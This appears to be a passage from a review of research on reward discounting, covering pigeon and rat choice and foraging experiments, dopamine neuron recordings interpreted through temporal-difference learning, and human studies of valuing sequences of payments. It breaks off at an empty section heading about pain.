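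Pigeons seem to give very little weight to the time between trials. In *Theories of probabilistic reinforcement*, Mazur gave them a choice between a red key that sometimes brought food after 5 seconds and a green key that always brought food after an adjustable delay. If the red key brings food half the time and trials are T seconds apart, a pigeon that maximises its rate of food should find the two keys equally good when the green key's delay is 10 + T seconds, because each trial without food uses up the interval as well as the 5-second wait. Lengthening the interval from 10 to 30 seconds should therefore raise that delay from 20 to 40 seconds. In two of Mazur's experiments, changing the interval had no systematic effect on the delay.

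A bird that discounted only the next reward would also ignore the interval, so better evidence for Hayden's explanation comes from changing how noticeable the delay is. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which animals looked less impatient when a cue showed how long the post-reward delay would last, and also when a small reward came at the end of it. The cue is stronger evidence than the small reward because it changes neither the amounts nor the delays.

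An idea-based account would also predict the effect of the cue, since on that account a consequence affects a choice when something brings it to mind. But the animals may not have known how long the delay was, particularly if it varied from trial to trial. To tell whether they didn't know the delay or knew it but weren't attending to it, an experimenter would first have to show that they had learned it, and then test whether a reminder still changed their choices.

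### When to leave and what to skip

Ecologists had for years used the average-reward objective under another name, counting time spent on one activity as reward lost elsewhere. In patch foraging, an animal feeds at a place where food gets scarcer as it eats, and it must decide when to leave for another. The ecologist Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that an animal maximises its long-run rate of food intake if it leaves when its current rate in the patch falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel time. This result is known as the marginal value theorem.

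Suppose a bush gives 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the next bush is five minutes away. A forager that leaves after three minutes gets 24 berries in eight minutes, or 3 per minute. Leaving after four gives 28 in nine, or 3.11 per minute, and leaving after five gives 30 in ten, or 3 again. The forager should leave after four minutes, when the next minute would bring only 2 berries. If the next bush is two minutes away, it should leave after three.

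Animals generally stay longer when the patch is rich or the journey is long, as the theorem predicts. They also tend to stay too long, which researchers call overharvesting. In the example, staying an extra minute reduces the forager's intake by less than 4 per cent, so overharvesting needn't be a serious failure.

The other standard problem is whether to accept an item or keep searching. Suppose a bird finds a food item after every S seconds of search. Half the items take 5 seconds to handle and half take 20, and all contain the same amount of food. If the bird skips the slow items, each meal takes on average two searches and 5 seconds of handling. It should skip them if this total, 2S + 5, is less than the 20 seconds needed to handle a slow item, which is true when S is less than 7.5. If searches take longer than that, it should accept every item. The best choice doesn't change if slow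 items become more common, as long as quick ones turn up as often as before.

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, describe animals as optimal, or nearly so, in decisions of this kind. Pigeons matched the optimum less closely when the psychologist Stephen Lea tested the 7.5-second prediction in 1979. They accepted more slow items as searches lengthened, but the change was gradual. They became as likely to accept a slow item as to refuse it only when searches took far longer than 7.5 seconds, so they were turning down food that a rate-maximiser would have waited for.

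Mazur tested hyperbolic discounting directly against rate maximisation. In *Choice in a successive-encounters procedure and hyperbolic decay of reinforcement*, Mazur gave pigeons a search period followed by an item they could accept or reject, and their choices agreed broadly with hyperbolic discounting. In *Effects of reinforcer delay and variability in a successive-encounters procedure*, Mazur (2008) kept the overall rate of food the same while changing the delay to the next possible food. Some searches had a fixed length and others varied. For example, under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per second, food that always comes after 10 seconds keeps 9 per cent of its value, but food that comes after 2 or 18 seconds, with equal odds, keeps 19 per cent on average. The average wait is 10 seconds in both cases, so a rate-maximiser would have no preference. The pigeons' preferences shifted in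 every comparison, as hyperbolic discounting predicted.

These birds clearly cared how soon food might next arrive, beyond its effect on the overall reward rate. They may still have given later meals some weight, because a discounted sum of future meals also gives the most weight to the nearest one.

### Rats in both tasks

Earlier researchers had fitted discount curves to animals' choices between two delayed rewards and used the curves to predict foraging. The predictions failed, and the animals usually came closer to maximising their reward rate when foraging. Hayden's explanation fits this pattern if animals understand patches better than artificial delays. Kane and colleagues instead suspected that the models were wrong. Most of the models included only the reward on the current trial, although a forager's decision to stay or leave changes what it can earn later, and all of them used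 discount curves with one adjustable number.

They therefore tested rats in a series of patch-foraging tasks and in a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The rats broadly followed the marginal value theorem, staying longer in richer patches and when finding a new patch took longer. Two changes then separated discounting from rate maximisation. The first made the rewards larger and the delays proportionally longer. Doubling every reward and delay leaves food per second unchanged, so a rate-maximiser should leave after the same number of harvests, but the rats stayed longer. The second compared delays before the reward with delays after it. A rate-maximiser should treat the two equally, but the rats were more sensitive to delays before the reward, in both the foraging and choice tasks.

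These results count against two popular explanations of overharvesting. One is that animals dislike turning down food in front of them, and the other is that a double helping doesn't seem twice as good to them. As researchers had proposed them, both explanations assume that the animal otherwise maximises its long-run reward rate, so neither predicts that a delay before the reward should affect behaviour differently from a delay after it.

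The model that fitted best across all the experiments was quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which combines a steep discount for the short term with a shallow one for the long term. One way to write it is

value = A[ωβ^D + (1 − ω)δ^D]

where β is the steep discount factor, δ is the shallow one, and ω is the weight on the steep part. It works like a group of exponential learners with only two members. Kane and colleagues also included rewards beyond the current trial, which gives the delay after a reward a cost, because it postpones later rewards.

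With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 per second, weighted equally, one reward now and another in 20 seconds are together worth 1 + 0.41 = 1.41 to a rat. Ten extra seconds before the first reward postpone both and reduce the total to 0.82. Ten extra seconds after it postpone only the second, and the total falls only to 1.37, because the steep part of the discounting has already had most of its effect by 20 seconds. The rat therefore gives some weight to a delay after a reward, but much less than to the same delay before it.

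For some rats, a curve fitted to foraging predicted behaviour in the other task as well as a curve fitted to that task. This is better evidence for a discounted sum of several future rewards than Mazur's lines, because the same curve worked in two different settings. It is also evidence against the simplest version of Hayden's explanation, in which animals ignore the post-reward delay. But the other rats' curves transferred less well, and a model with two discount factors can fit many patterns.

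### What an option is worth to a rate-maximiser

Sutlief and colleagues analyse theoretically what discount curve an animal would have if it maximised reward rate perfectly. They divide the animal's time into time inside the option it is considering and time outside it. Suppose the option gives a reward r and takes t seconds, and the animal spends T seconds outside and gains a reward R between one such option and the next. If it accepts the option, its overall reward rate is (r + R)/(t + T).

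The option's value is the immediate reward, v, that would serve the animal equally well. Taking v at once would earn (v + R)/T, and setting the two rates equal gives

v = (r − tR/T)/(1 + t/T)

Time lowers an option's value in two ways in this formula. The numerator subtracts what the animal would ordinarily have earned elsewhere in t seconds, which Sutlief and colleagues call the opportunity cost. The denominator spreads the gain over a longer cycle, which they call the apportionment cost. If the animal earns nothing outside the option, the numerator is just r, and the formula becomes the hyperbola r/(1 + t/T), with k = 1/T. A perfect rate-maximiser then looks like a hyperbolic discounter, even though it doesn't value a reward less just because it comes later.

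Other supposed errors follow from the same formula. Suppose an animal spends 10 seconds outside the option and earns 1 there. A reward of 4 that takes 10 seconds is worth (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, or 38 per cent of its face value, while a reward of 8 is worth 3.5, or 44 per cent. Larger rewards therefore keep a greater share of their value, which is known as the magnitude effect. A loss of 4 over the same time is equivalent to an immediate loss of 2.5, or 63 per cent, so losses seem to fade more slowly than gains. Pigeons and rats, unlike people, show no reliable magnitude effect. This fits the formula if they earn nothing between trials, because the percentage then doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

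Real animals still choose the smaller, sooner reward when waiting would earn them more. Sutlief and colleagues attribute this to a single error, which they call malapportionment, in which animals give too little weight to time outside an option compared with time inside it. Their hypothesis extends Hayden's idea about the delay after a reward to all the time an animal spends outside the option.

This error would harm some decisions but not others. Suppose an animal earns 2 units of reward during 20 seconds outside, which is 0.1 per second. It judges that rate correctly but treats the 20 seconds as only 5.

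| Option | Value with outside time fully counted | Value with a quarter counted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 after 5 s | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 7 after 20 s | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 after 20 s | −0.5 | −0.2 |

An animal offered one option at a time should accept any option with a positive value. The error never changes a value's sign, so the animal still accepts the first two options and rejects the third. But when it has to choose between the first two, it wrongly prefers the quick reward of 3. This happens because the error enlarges t/T in the denominator, which reduces the value of long options more than that of short ones.

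The argument shows that a hyperbolic curve in an animal's choices doesn't prove that the animal is discounting. But it doesn't explain why Lea's pigeons rejected slow items that yielded more than the background rate. Undercounting the time outside a pursuit would not cause this, and if the pigeons knew both rates, they should have accepted the items. The formula also covers only starting a pursuit, so overharvesting, which is about ending one, needs another explanation.

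### Hungry birds and short waits

Most of this evidence comes from hungry, experienced animals facing delays of seconds. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, used six male pigeons that had already been in several other experiments. They kept the birds at 80 per cent of their free-feeding weight and gave each one 40 to 45 trials a day. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, whatever the bird did.

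The curves come from short delays, so extending them to longer ones is risky. With k = 1 per second, food a day away would keep about a hundred-thousandth of its value. No bird with that curve would store food for the next day, yet some species do. A bird at four-fifths of its normal weight also has good reason to want food quickly, so its choices may reflect its hunger as much as how it values delay in general.

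Heavy training gives the behavioural claim a favourable test, since the animals can learn from experience which option yields more reward. When they still choose the poorer one, they do so despite that advantage. Training helps much less in testing the motivational claim. After thousands of pecks, a pigeon may have a stored value for each key, or just a habit of pecking the one that used to bring food quickly. Sutlief and colleagues point out that an animal could maximise its reward rate without calculating what any option is worth. To find out whether the brain computes a discounted value, researchers have to record from it while the animal waits.

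## Brain recordings: what dopamine neurons compute

Researchers looking for a discounted value in the brain have mostly recorded from dopamine neurons. These lie in the midbrain and release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in many other brain areas, especially the striatum, where Byrnes places most of his learned predictors. In the 1990s researchers noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles the reward prediction error in TD learning. The formula for that error contains a discount factor, so if the neurons do signal this error, recordings can also show how steeply they discount future reward.

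### One cue and one drop of juice

The reward prediction error in TD learning, or TD error for short, is

TD error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives on this step, V(now) is the value of the situation the animal is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a light, waits, and gets a drop of juice worth 1. The light comes after long, unpredictable gaps, so we can treat the value of the gap as 0.

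On the first trial every value is 0, so the only error comes when the juice arrives, and it is 1. This error raises the value of waiting. On later trials, because waiting now has value, the step from the light to the wait also produces a positive error, which raises the value of the light. With γ = 0.9, learning stops when waiting is worth 1 and the light is worth 0.9.

| Moment | First trial | After learning | After learning, juice withheld |
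|---|---|---|---|
| The light appears | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The wait begins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The juice is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

After learning, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. The juice produces none, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in monkeys. In *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993) recorded from dopamine neurons while monkeys learned a task in successive steps. In a later review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, Schultz (2013) reports that 75 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons fire a burst after unexpected food or drink. The burst starts within a tenth of a second. A fully predicted reward produces no burst, and a reward that is worse than predicted makes the neurons fire less than usual.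 Most dopamine neurons also respond to cues that predict reward. Hollerman and Schultz (1998) showed in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* that timing also matters. When juice came half a second late, firing dropped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived.

Older theories of learning already included a prediction error at the moment of reward. TD learning also predicts the burst of dopamine firing at the cue, which is the main reason researchers preferred it.

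The predictions behind these bursts draw on more than stored experience of reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which an animal first meets cue A followed by cue B, with no reward, and later gets rewards after B alone. Dopamine neurons then respond to A, although no reward ever followed it. Schultz reports that in a task with very faint stimuli, the neurons responded to a stimulus when the monkey indicated that it had detected it, but not when the monkey missed the same stimulus. Both results fit an account on which the brain evaluates whatever the animal currently has in mind, but they fit model-based maximising just as well, since an animal can't count a reward that it has no reason to expect.

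### Longer delays, smaller bursts

Kobayashi and Schultz (2008), in *Influence of Reward Delays on Responses of Dopamine Neurons*, tested discounting directly. They first let monkeys choose between sooner and later juice. The monkeys valued the same amount of juice about 25 per cent less when it came after 4 seconds rather than 2, about 50 per cent less after 8 seconds and about 75 per cent less after 16. They then showed the monkeys cues that each predicted the same amount of juice after a different delay, with no choice to make. The dopamine neurons' burst of firing at the cue shrank steadily as the delay grew from 2 to 16 seconds, and a hyperbola fitted the decline better than an exponential.

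The two curves are close together over this range, as a calculation from the monkeys' choices shows.

| Delay | Loss of value in choices | Hyperbola, k = 0.3 per second | Exponential, γ = 0.89 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| 8 s | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 16 s | 75% | 72% | 80% |

The difference is so small that the result depends heavily on how researchers measure each response. Kobayashi and Schultz used the response to unannounced juice as the response at zero delay. A later team led by Paul Masset objected that unannounced juice is also startling, which makes the burst larger. Suppose a neuron discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 per second, so that its bursts should measure 10 at no delay, 8.1 at 2 seconds and 6.6 at 4 seconds. If surprise raises the first figure to 15, the burst seems to shrink by 46 per cent over the first two seconds and 19 per cent over the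 next two. This slowing decline looks like hyperbolic discounting, even though the neuron discounts exponentially.

The juice itself also caused larger bursts after longer waits, although the simple theory predicts no burst for a reward the monkey expects. Schultz suggests that animals are less sure when a long delay will end, so the juice is always somewhat surprising.

### Bursts that reflect several rewards

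A multistep task for monkeys can distinguish the summation rule from the switch rule, which cues for a single reward can't do. The monkey looks for the one target out of three that gives juice, and can then choose it twice more for further juice. If the monkey searches perfectly, its chance of juice is 1/3 on the first search, 1/2 on the second if the first failed, 1 on the third if both failed, and 1 on each repeat. With γ = 0.66 per trial and later rounds left out, the value at the start of each trial is as follows.

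| Rule | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all rewards in the round | 1.46 | 1.74 | 2.10 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Next reward only, discounted | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward on this trial only (γ = 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rules differ most over the repeats. The monkey is equally sure of juice on the last search and on both repeats, so a value that covers only the next reward stays level, while a sum of future rewards falls because fewer remain. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a 2020 study of monkeys, describes a neuron whose response to the start of a trial rose over the three searches and fell over the repeats. A discounted sum with γ = 0.66 best fitted the neuron's responses. In earlier recordings from a multistep task, dopamine responses closely followed the discounted sum of future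 rewards, and in 2013 Schultz called them the most complete match to TD learning so far.

This is the best evidence in the recordings against Byrnes's suspicion that the brain is close to the switch rule. It isn't conclusive for the whole brain, because the same 2020 study describes another neuron, nearer the top and side of the midbrain, that fitted γ = 0, with no weight on later trials. A monkey's interest might also fade towards the end of a round. But something in the monkey's brain evidently responds to how many drops are left, not only to the next one.

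### Different horizons in different places

If some dopamine neurons predict reward much further ahead than others, the brain isn't using a single discount factor. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, found that the time horizon of dopamine signals varies in a regular pattern across the rat striatum. They put a fluorescent dopamine sensor and optical fibres into three parts of the striatum: the dorsolateral part, associated with movement; the dorsomedial part, associated with cognition; and the ventral part, associated with motivation.

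In the experiment on delays, five rats learned that different tones meant a sugar pellet might come in 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Dopamine rose more for shorter delays in every region recorded, but by different proportions. The tone for 0.6 seconds produced almost as large a response as an unannounced pellet in the ventral striatum, but a much smaller one in the dorsolateral striatum. Mohebi and colleagues found that discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum, whether they fitted exponentials or hyperbolas.

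The regions fell in the same order for past rewards. In another task, rats poked their noses into a port, and the chance of a reward changed without warning. For each region, Mohebi and colleagues found the length of recent reward history that best predicted its response to the next reward. This length was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum.

A long horizon makes it harder to tell cues apart, which explains an odd result from a third experiment. Thirteen rats learned tones that meant a 75, 25 or 0 per cent chance of a pellet. Ventral dopamine responses were slow to differ between the tones, and even after 15 days dopamine still rose at the tone that never brought food. Mohebi and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation by giving the ventral part a time constant of 1,000 seconds. Trials came about 25 seconds apart and yielded half a pellet on average,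 so a horizon of 1,000 seconds covers about 20 pellets whichever tone has just sounded. The best and worst tones differ by only 0.75 of a pellet, which is small compared with 20. With the 10-second constant that the simulation used for the dorsomedial part, almost all the value comes from the present trial, so the tones are easy to tell apart.

Mohebi and colleagues also suggest why discounting is fast in the dorsolateral striatum. Activity there changes quickly from one pattern to the next, so a fixed discount at each change would add up faster, much as it did when Kurth-Nelson and Redish split a wait into more steps.

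### The discount factors of single neurons

A fibre in the striatum measures dopamine from many neurons together, so it can't show any one neuron's curve. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded from single neurons in mice. To identify dopamine neurons, they gave them a light-sensitive protein and checked which neurons fired in response to light.

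Eight mice learned four odours that meant water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Of 78 identified neurons, Masset and colleagues analysed the 50 that responded strongly and consistently enough to fit. Exponential curves fitted single neurons better than hyperbolas did. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At one standard deviation above the mean, 0.77, water 1.5 seconds away keeps 68 per cent of its value and water 9.375 seconds away keeps 9 per cent. At one standard deviation below, 0.35, the figures are 21 per cent and about 0.005 per cent.

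Masset and colleagues conclude that each neuron follows the textbook rule of exponential discounting, and that an animal's hyperbolic choices may come from a mix of neurons with different discount rates, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulation.

A spread of discount factors also makes it possible to work out a reward's delay separately from its amount, which a single discount factor does not. For example, two neurons with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per second would respond to a reward of 1 in one second with 0.5 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.63. For the same reward in three seconds, they would respond with 0.125 and 0.512, a ratio of 0.24. Doubling the reward doubles both responses, so the ratio depends only on the delay. Masset and colleagues used a version of this calculation to recover the delays from the mouse neurons, estimating the discount factors from half of the trials and testing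 them on the other half. For all but the shortest of the four delays, this worked better than a model with one shared discount factor.

They then looked for the same discount factors in a different task. Mice watched a virtual corridor move past for 7.35 seconds before getting a reward. As the end of the corridor approached, firing rose steadily in 53 of 90 neurons (from 13 mice) and fell in 32. The TD error can explain both patterns. Suppose the value of the mouse's position rises from 0.8 to 1 over one step, with no reward yet. The error is γ × 1 − 0.8, which is 0.1 for a neuron with γ = 0.9 but −0.2 for a neuron with γ = 0.6. The same approach can therefore raise firing in a neuron that discounts future reward only slightly and lower it in one that discounts it heavily.

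Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day. They estimated the discount factors separately for each task, and a neuron's discount factor in one task predicted its rank in the other moderately well (r = 0.45). This is a demanding test because the tasks differ in almost everything except the reward. The result suggests that the discount factor is a property of the neuron rather than the task, and it is harder to explain if the curves are just a convenient description of the data.

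However, Masset and colleagues found no relation in either task between the discount factors of a mouse's neurons and how the mouse itself discounted. They used licking before the reward to measure the mouse's own discounting.

In the same issue of *Nature*, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, reported a similar spread in neurons also identified with light. The supplement lists 43 neurons from six mice. The neurons differed in how they responded to both the size and the delay of a reward. Sousa and colleagues could use less than half a second of activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how likely each amount of reward was at each time. The timing in this map correlated with when the mice began to anticipate the reward.

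This map holds more information than a discounted sum. An animal could use it to calculate an exponentially discounted sum, a hyperbolically discounted one, a reward rate or the expected next reward, and could change the formula when its needs change. If other parts of the brain use the map, the exponential curves in dopamine neurons store when rewards will come, without committing the animal to discounting rewards exponentially. So far, researchers have shown that they can read the map themselves, but not that the brain does.

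### A circuit that subtracts the past

Correlations between neurons' firing and a formula don't show where the calculation happens. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) triggered the signals artificially in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from a laboratory that also took part in the Masset study. They worked mainly on neurons in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, that carry a dopamine receptor called D1.

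In the first experiment, five mice smelled an odour and then, instead of water, received a flash of light that made dopamine fibres in this area release dopamine. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour, to dip when the expected flash didn't come, and to rise less at the flash itself. These are the three signs in the juice example, and they appeared even though no food or drink followed the odour. The effects were small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. The D1 neurons responded more and more to the odour but not to the dopamine itself, as neurons that store values should.

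Campbell and colleagues then activated the D1 neurons in untrained mice with seven patterns of light, and measured the dopamine that followed. The dopamine matched γV(now) − V(before), where V is the activity of the D1 neurons. This is the TD error one step later, without the reward term. The clearest evidence came from steady stimulation. Suppose V jumps from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and drops back to 0, in steps of one second.

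| | Start | While V stays at 1 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of change (γ = 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| TD formula, γ = 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.47 | −1 |

Dopamine rose at the start and dipped at the end, as both formulas predict. In between, it settled below its normal level, and sank lower when the stimulation was stronger. Only a discount factor below 1 predicts this. Intuitively, an animal that discounts is slightly disappointed when a reward stays equally promising but gets no closer.

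The best-fitting γ was 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 of Masset and colleagues, who had used natural rewards. Campbell and colleagues note that the neurons in the Sousa study averaged about 0.9. A reward ten seconds away keeps about a third of its value at 0.9, but less than a five-hundredth at 0.53. Laboratories also differ on which regions discount fastest. Campbell and colleagues estimated slightly slower discounting in the dorsal striatum than in the nucleus accumbens, though the difference could be chance. Mohebi and colleagues found the fastest discounting in the dorsolateral striatum.

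To check that the circuit matters for real rewards, Campbell and colleagues silenced the area with a drug while mice smelled an odour that predicted water. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to the predicted water grew, as though the odour predicted less reward. The response to unpredicted water didn't change.

This is stronger evidence for the circuit claim than any recording alone, because the researchers controlled V and observed the subtraction. But the circuit would perform the same subtraction on any input. If activity in the D1 neurons represented how good a thought seems, as Byrnes's account might have it, dopamine would follow changes in that value, and the formula would fit equally well.

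### Looking back from the reward

Some researchers doubt that dopamine is a TD error. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco, presents the most developed alternative. In TD learning, an animal predicts at each cue what will follow, whereas Jeong and colleagues propose that it looks back from each reward to find out what came before.

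Suppose a mouse hears 60 tones in an hour and gets 40 drops of sugar water, 30 of them just after a tone. Looking back from the drops, it finds that a tone preceded 75 per cent of them (30/40). It can then predict how likely a tone is to bring a drop by multiplying this figure by the ratio of drops to tones, which gives 0.75 × 40/60 = 0.5. A TD learner would get the same 0.5 by counting forward from the tones. On the retrospective account, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes, and the signal is not a prediction error, though it often resembles one.

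The accounts' predictions differ in some unusual situations. When Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times with no cue, the dopamine response to it grew with experience. In a simple TD model, the predicted reward in that place would rise, so the prediction errors should stay the same or shrink. TD learning could still explain the result if the mice were also learning to recognise the first sign of a delivery, which would make the response grow for a while.

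Results from later experiments are mixed. In *Few-shot learning*, a 2023 preprint from the same laboratory, Burke and colleagues gave one group of mice a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward as another over the same total time. The first group learned about as much from each pairing as the second did from ten, and their dopamine responses scaled the same way. The retrospective account predicts this. Textbook TD learning can accommodate it by assuming that animals learn more per trial when rewards are rare, but it doesn't explain why they would.

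*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, by Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), favours TD learning. Mice learned that an odour predicted water, and then began to get extra water between trials. Licking and dopamine at the odour declined when the extra water came unannounced, but not when a different odour announced it. In both cases the first odour preceded the same smaller share of all the water, so an animal that learned by looking back from each drop to what came before it should have responded less to the odour, and by the same amount. A TD learner would respond differently in the two cases if it represented the gap between trials as a separate situation, because unannounced water makes the gap more valuable and the odour therefore less of an improvement. But Garr and colleagues (2024) weakened the link between one cue and its reward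 in rats, and found that the causal model explained dopamine better than a standard TD model did.

Campbell and colleagues report that an earlier study did not see the signs of a TD error develop when stimulation of dopamine fibres replaced the reward. They did see them, though the effects were small enough to miss. Their direct stimulation of D1 neurons is harder for the retrospective account to explain, because the untrained mice had no relevant experience to look back on. On present evidence, TD learning explains more of what dopamine does from moment to moment, while the retrospective account better explains how fast animals learn. If the retrospective account turned out to be entirely right, discount factors fitted to dopamine would lose most of their meaning, and the circuit claim would lose its best support.

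### Whether the brain holds values at all

Hayden, whose review questioned discounting in animals, and the neuroscientist Yael Niv make a more general objection in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). Economists use value to mean an amount on a common scale, so that an apple can be worth twice as much as a pear and the same as ten minutes of rest. Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain computes such amounts by default or uses them to choose. Many neurons fire more when an animal faces a better option, but a better option also attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous movement, so the firing may reflect value, attention or movement.

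Hayden and Niv suggest that animals learn directly what to do. When a rat presses the left lever, its tendency to press left grows a little if it does better than usual and shrinks if it does worse. After enough presses, the rat reliably picks the better lever without ever storing what either lever is worth. Hayden and Niv also point to research on rules of thumb, which shows that people can make many choices without assigning values to the options. One example is Ericson and colleagues' rule for comparing payments due at different times.

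The objection is more convincing for choice than for dopamine. The rat needs some estimate of how well it usually does to know that it has done better, and the recordings suggest that dopamine neurons use an estimate that reflects amount, delay and probability. But a brain could use this estimate only to learn and never to compare options. Many artificial agents work like that, with one part that estimates value and another that chooses actions. The dopamine signal may also carry information about more than value. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews evidence that dopamine also supports learning about features of a reward that don't affect its value.

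If Hayden and Niv are right, the circuit claim could be true and the motivational claim false even for a rat at a lever. The rat's dopamine neurons could compute discounted values while the rat pressed left out of habit.

### From seconds to years

The discounting in these neurons, like that in the foraging game and the hungry pigeons, is too steep to explain the plans that people make. Even with the 1,000-second time constant that Mohebi and colleagues chose for their simulation, a reward a day away has practically no value. Second-by-second discounting by neurons like these can't explain why a woman books a holiday for next year.

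The brain may discount by longer steps when it plans, or it may have slower neurons that nobody has recorded yet. Mohebi and colleagues' results make it reasonable to expect a wide range of horizons, and in multistep tasks some neurons discount by the trial as well as by the second. But the idea that the formula extends from seconds to a year is a hypothesis about other circuits or longer steps, and recordings from mice waiting for water don't test it.

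## Experiments on sequences: whether worth adds up over time

Choices between single payments can't show whether people add up rewards over time, so researchers have to offer several rewards in a row and test whether the later ones affect the choice. Other researchers have had people experience two unpleasant episodes and then asked which one they would repeat. The results seem to conflict. When choosing between series of rewards, people and rats roughly add up the rewards in each, but people looking back on an experience give almost no weight to how long it lasted.

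### Several payments instead of one

Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, asked 25 people to choose between hypothetical immediate and delayed payments. The delayed option was often three payments of $1,000, with the first due in 3 to 84 months and the others at intervals of one or five years. In other rounds it was a single payment of $1,000 or $3,000. For each schedule, 14 choices narrowed down the immediate sum that the person found equally good.

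The researchers then compared several formulas. The one they call the parallel model discounts each payment separately along a hyperbola and adds the results:

V = A/(1 + kD₁) + A/(1 + kD₂) + A/(1 + kD₃)

In the additive model, each payment is discounted hyperbolically on its own and the results are summed. With k = 0.1 per year, payments of $1,000 in one, two and three years are worth $909, $833 and $769, or about $2,510 together. The main alternative was a version of TD learning that discounts hyperbolically one step at a time. In that version, nearby payments raise each other's value, so a series is worth more than the total of its payments valued separately.

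The parallel model fitted the choices reliably better. Simulated choices with the same amount of noise showed that the method could tell the two models apart. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. An exponential sum did not fit reliably worse than a hyperbolic one, and it was the best model for 7 of the 25 people, more than any other model.

None of the formulas matched the switch rule, which counts only the next payment. Under that rule, the three payments in the example are worth $909, the same as the first alone. To give the same value, the parallel model would need k to rise about thirteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.3. When Zarr and colleagues fitted each schedule separately, the average k was higher for the series (0.26 and 0.19) than for the single payments (0.14 and 0.09). But this rise is much smaller than thirteenfold, and it may be due to chance because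 k varied so much from person to person. So most of these people were probably not ignoring the two later payments.

The result seems to hold for real money too. Zarr and colleagues report that the parallel model also accurately predicted choices about real payments in an earlier study by Kirby (2006). Kirby had concluded that the present values of delayed rewards are "approximately additive".

This is evidence against a strict switch rule, but only weak evidence against Byrnes's wider account. All three payments were on the screen, and multiplying $1,000 by three is easy. Byrnes also expects people to take a weighted sum over whatever they have in mind, and the display brought every payment to mind.

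### Rats and bundles

Rats get no list of payments, so they provide a better test. Brunner and Gibbon (1995) let rats choose between food spread out over time and the same kind of food delivered all at once after a varied delay. According to Zarr and colleagues, the results fitted a model in which each reward loses value independently of the others. Mitchell and Rosenthal (2003), in *Effects of multiple delayed rewards on delay discounting*, added another delayed reward to rats' choices. An additive model fitted well but not perfectly. The rats liked the delayed option less than the model predicted when the additional reward was 8 or 16 seconds away, and more when it was 0 or 4 seconds away.

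Bundling, the self-control method Ainslie describes, provides another test, because it should make an animal more patient only if later rewards count. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found that rats become more patient when their rewards come in bundles.

The idea that a personal rule works by changing what people think about is hard to apply to rats. Rats might treat a quick series as one large reward, but that probably wouldn't explain their greater patience, because tripling every reward leaves the ratio between them the same, and rats aren't reliably more patient about larger amounts. The bundling result is therefore fairly good evidence that later rewards count, though not that they add up exactly.

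### Sequences that get better

Discounting implies that people should want the best things first. Suppose a good dinner is worth 10, an ordinary one is worth 6, and γ is 0.9 per month. Having the good dinner this month and the ordinary one next month is worth 10 + 5.4 = 15.4, while the reverse order is worth 6 + 9 = 15. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1993) pointed out that people often want a sequence to improve, the opposite of what the formula predicts.

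If someone would rather have a single good dinner this month than next month, her discount curve must give this month the greater weight. If she would also save the good dinner for next month when she is having a plainer one as well, the curve must give next month the greater weight. No discount curve can do both, so the value of a dinner must depend on what comes before or after it.

Her choices can still maximise a discounted sum if the reward depends on what she has become used to. Suppose each dinner's reward is its ordinary worth minus half the worth of the dinner before, with no dinner before the first. With the good dinner first, the rewards are 10 and 6 − 5 = 1, for a discounted total of 10.9. With the good dinner last, they are 6 and 10 − 3 = 7, for a total of 12.3. She therefore saves the good dinner for last, but still wants a single good dinner as soon as possible. So a preference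 for improvement is evidence against adding up fixed amounts, but not against adding up rewards in general.

### Ninety seconds of pain instead of sixty

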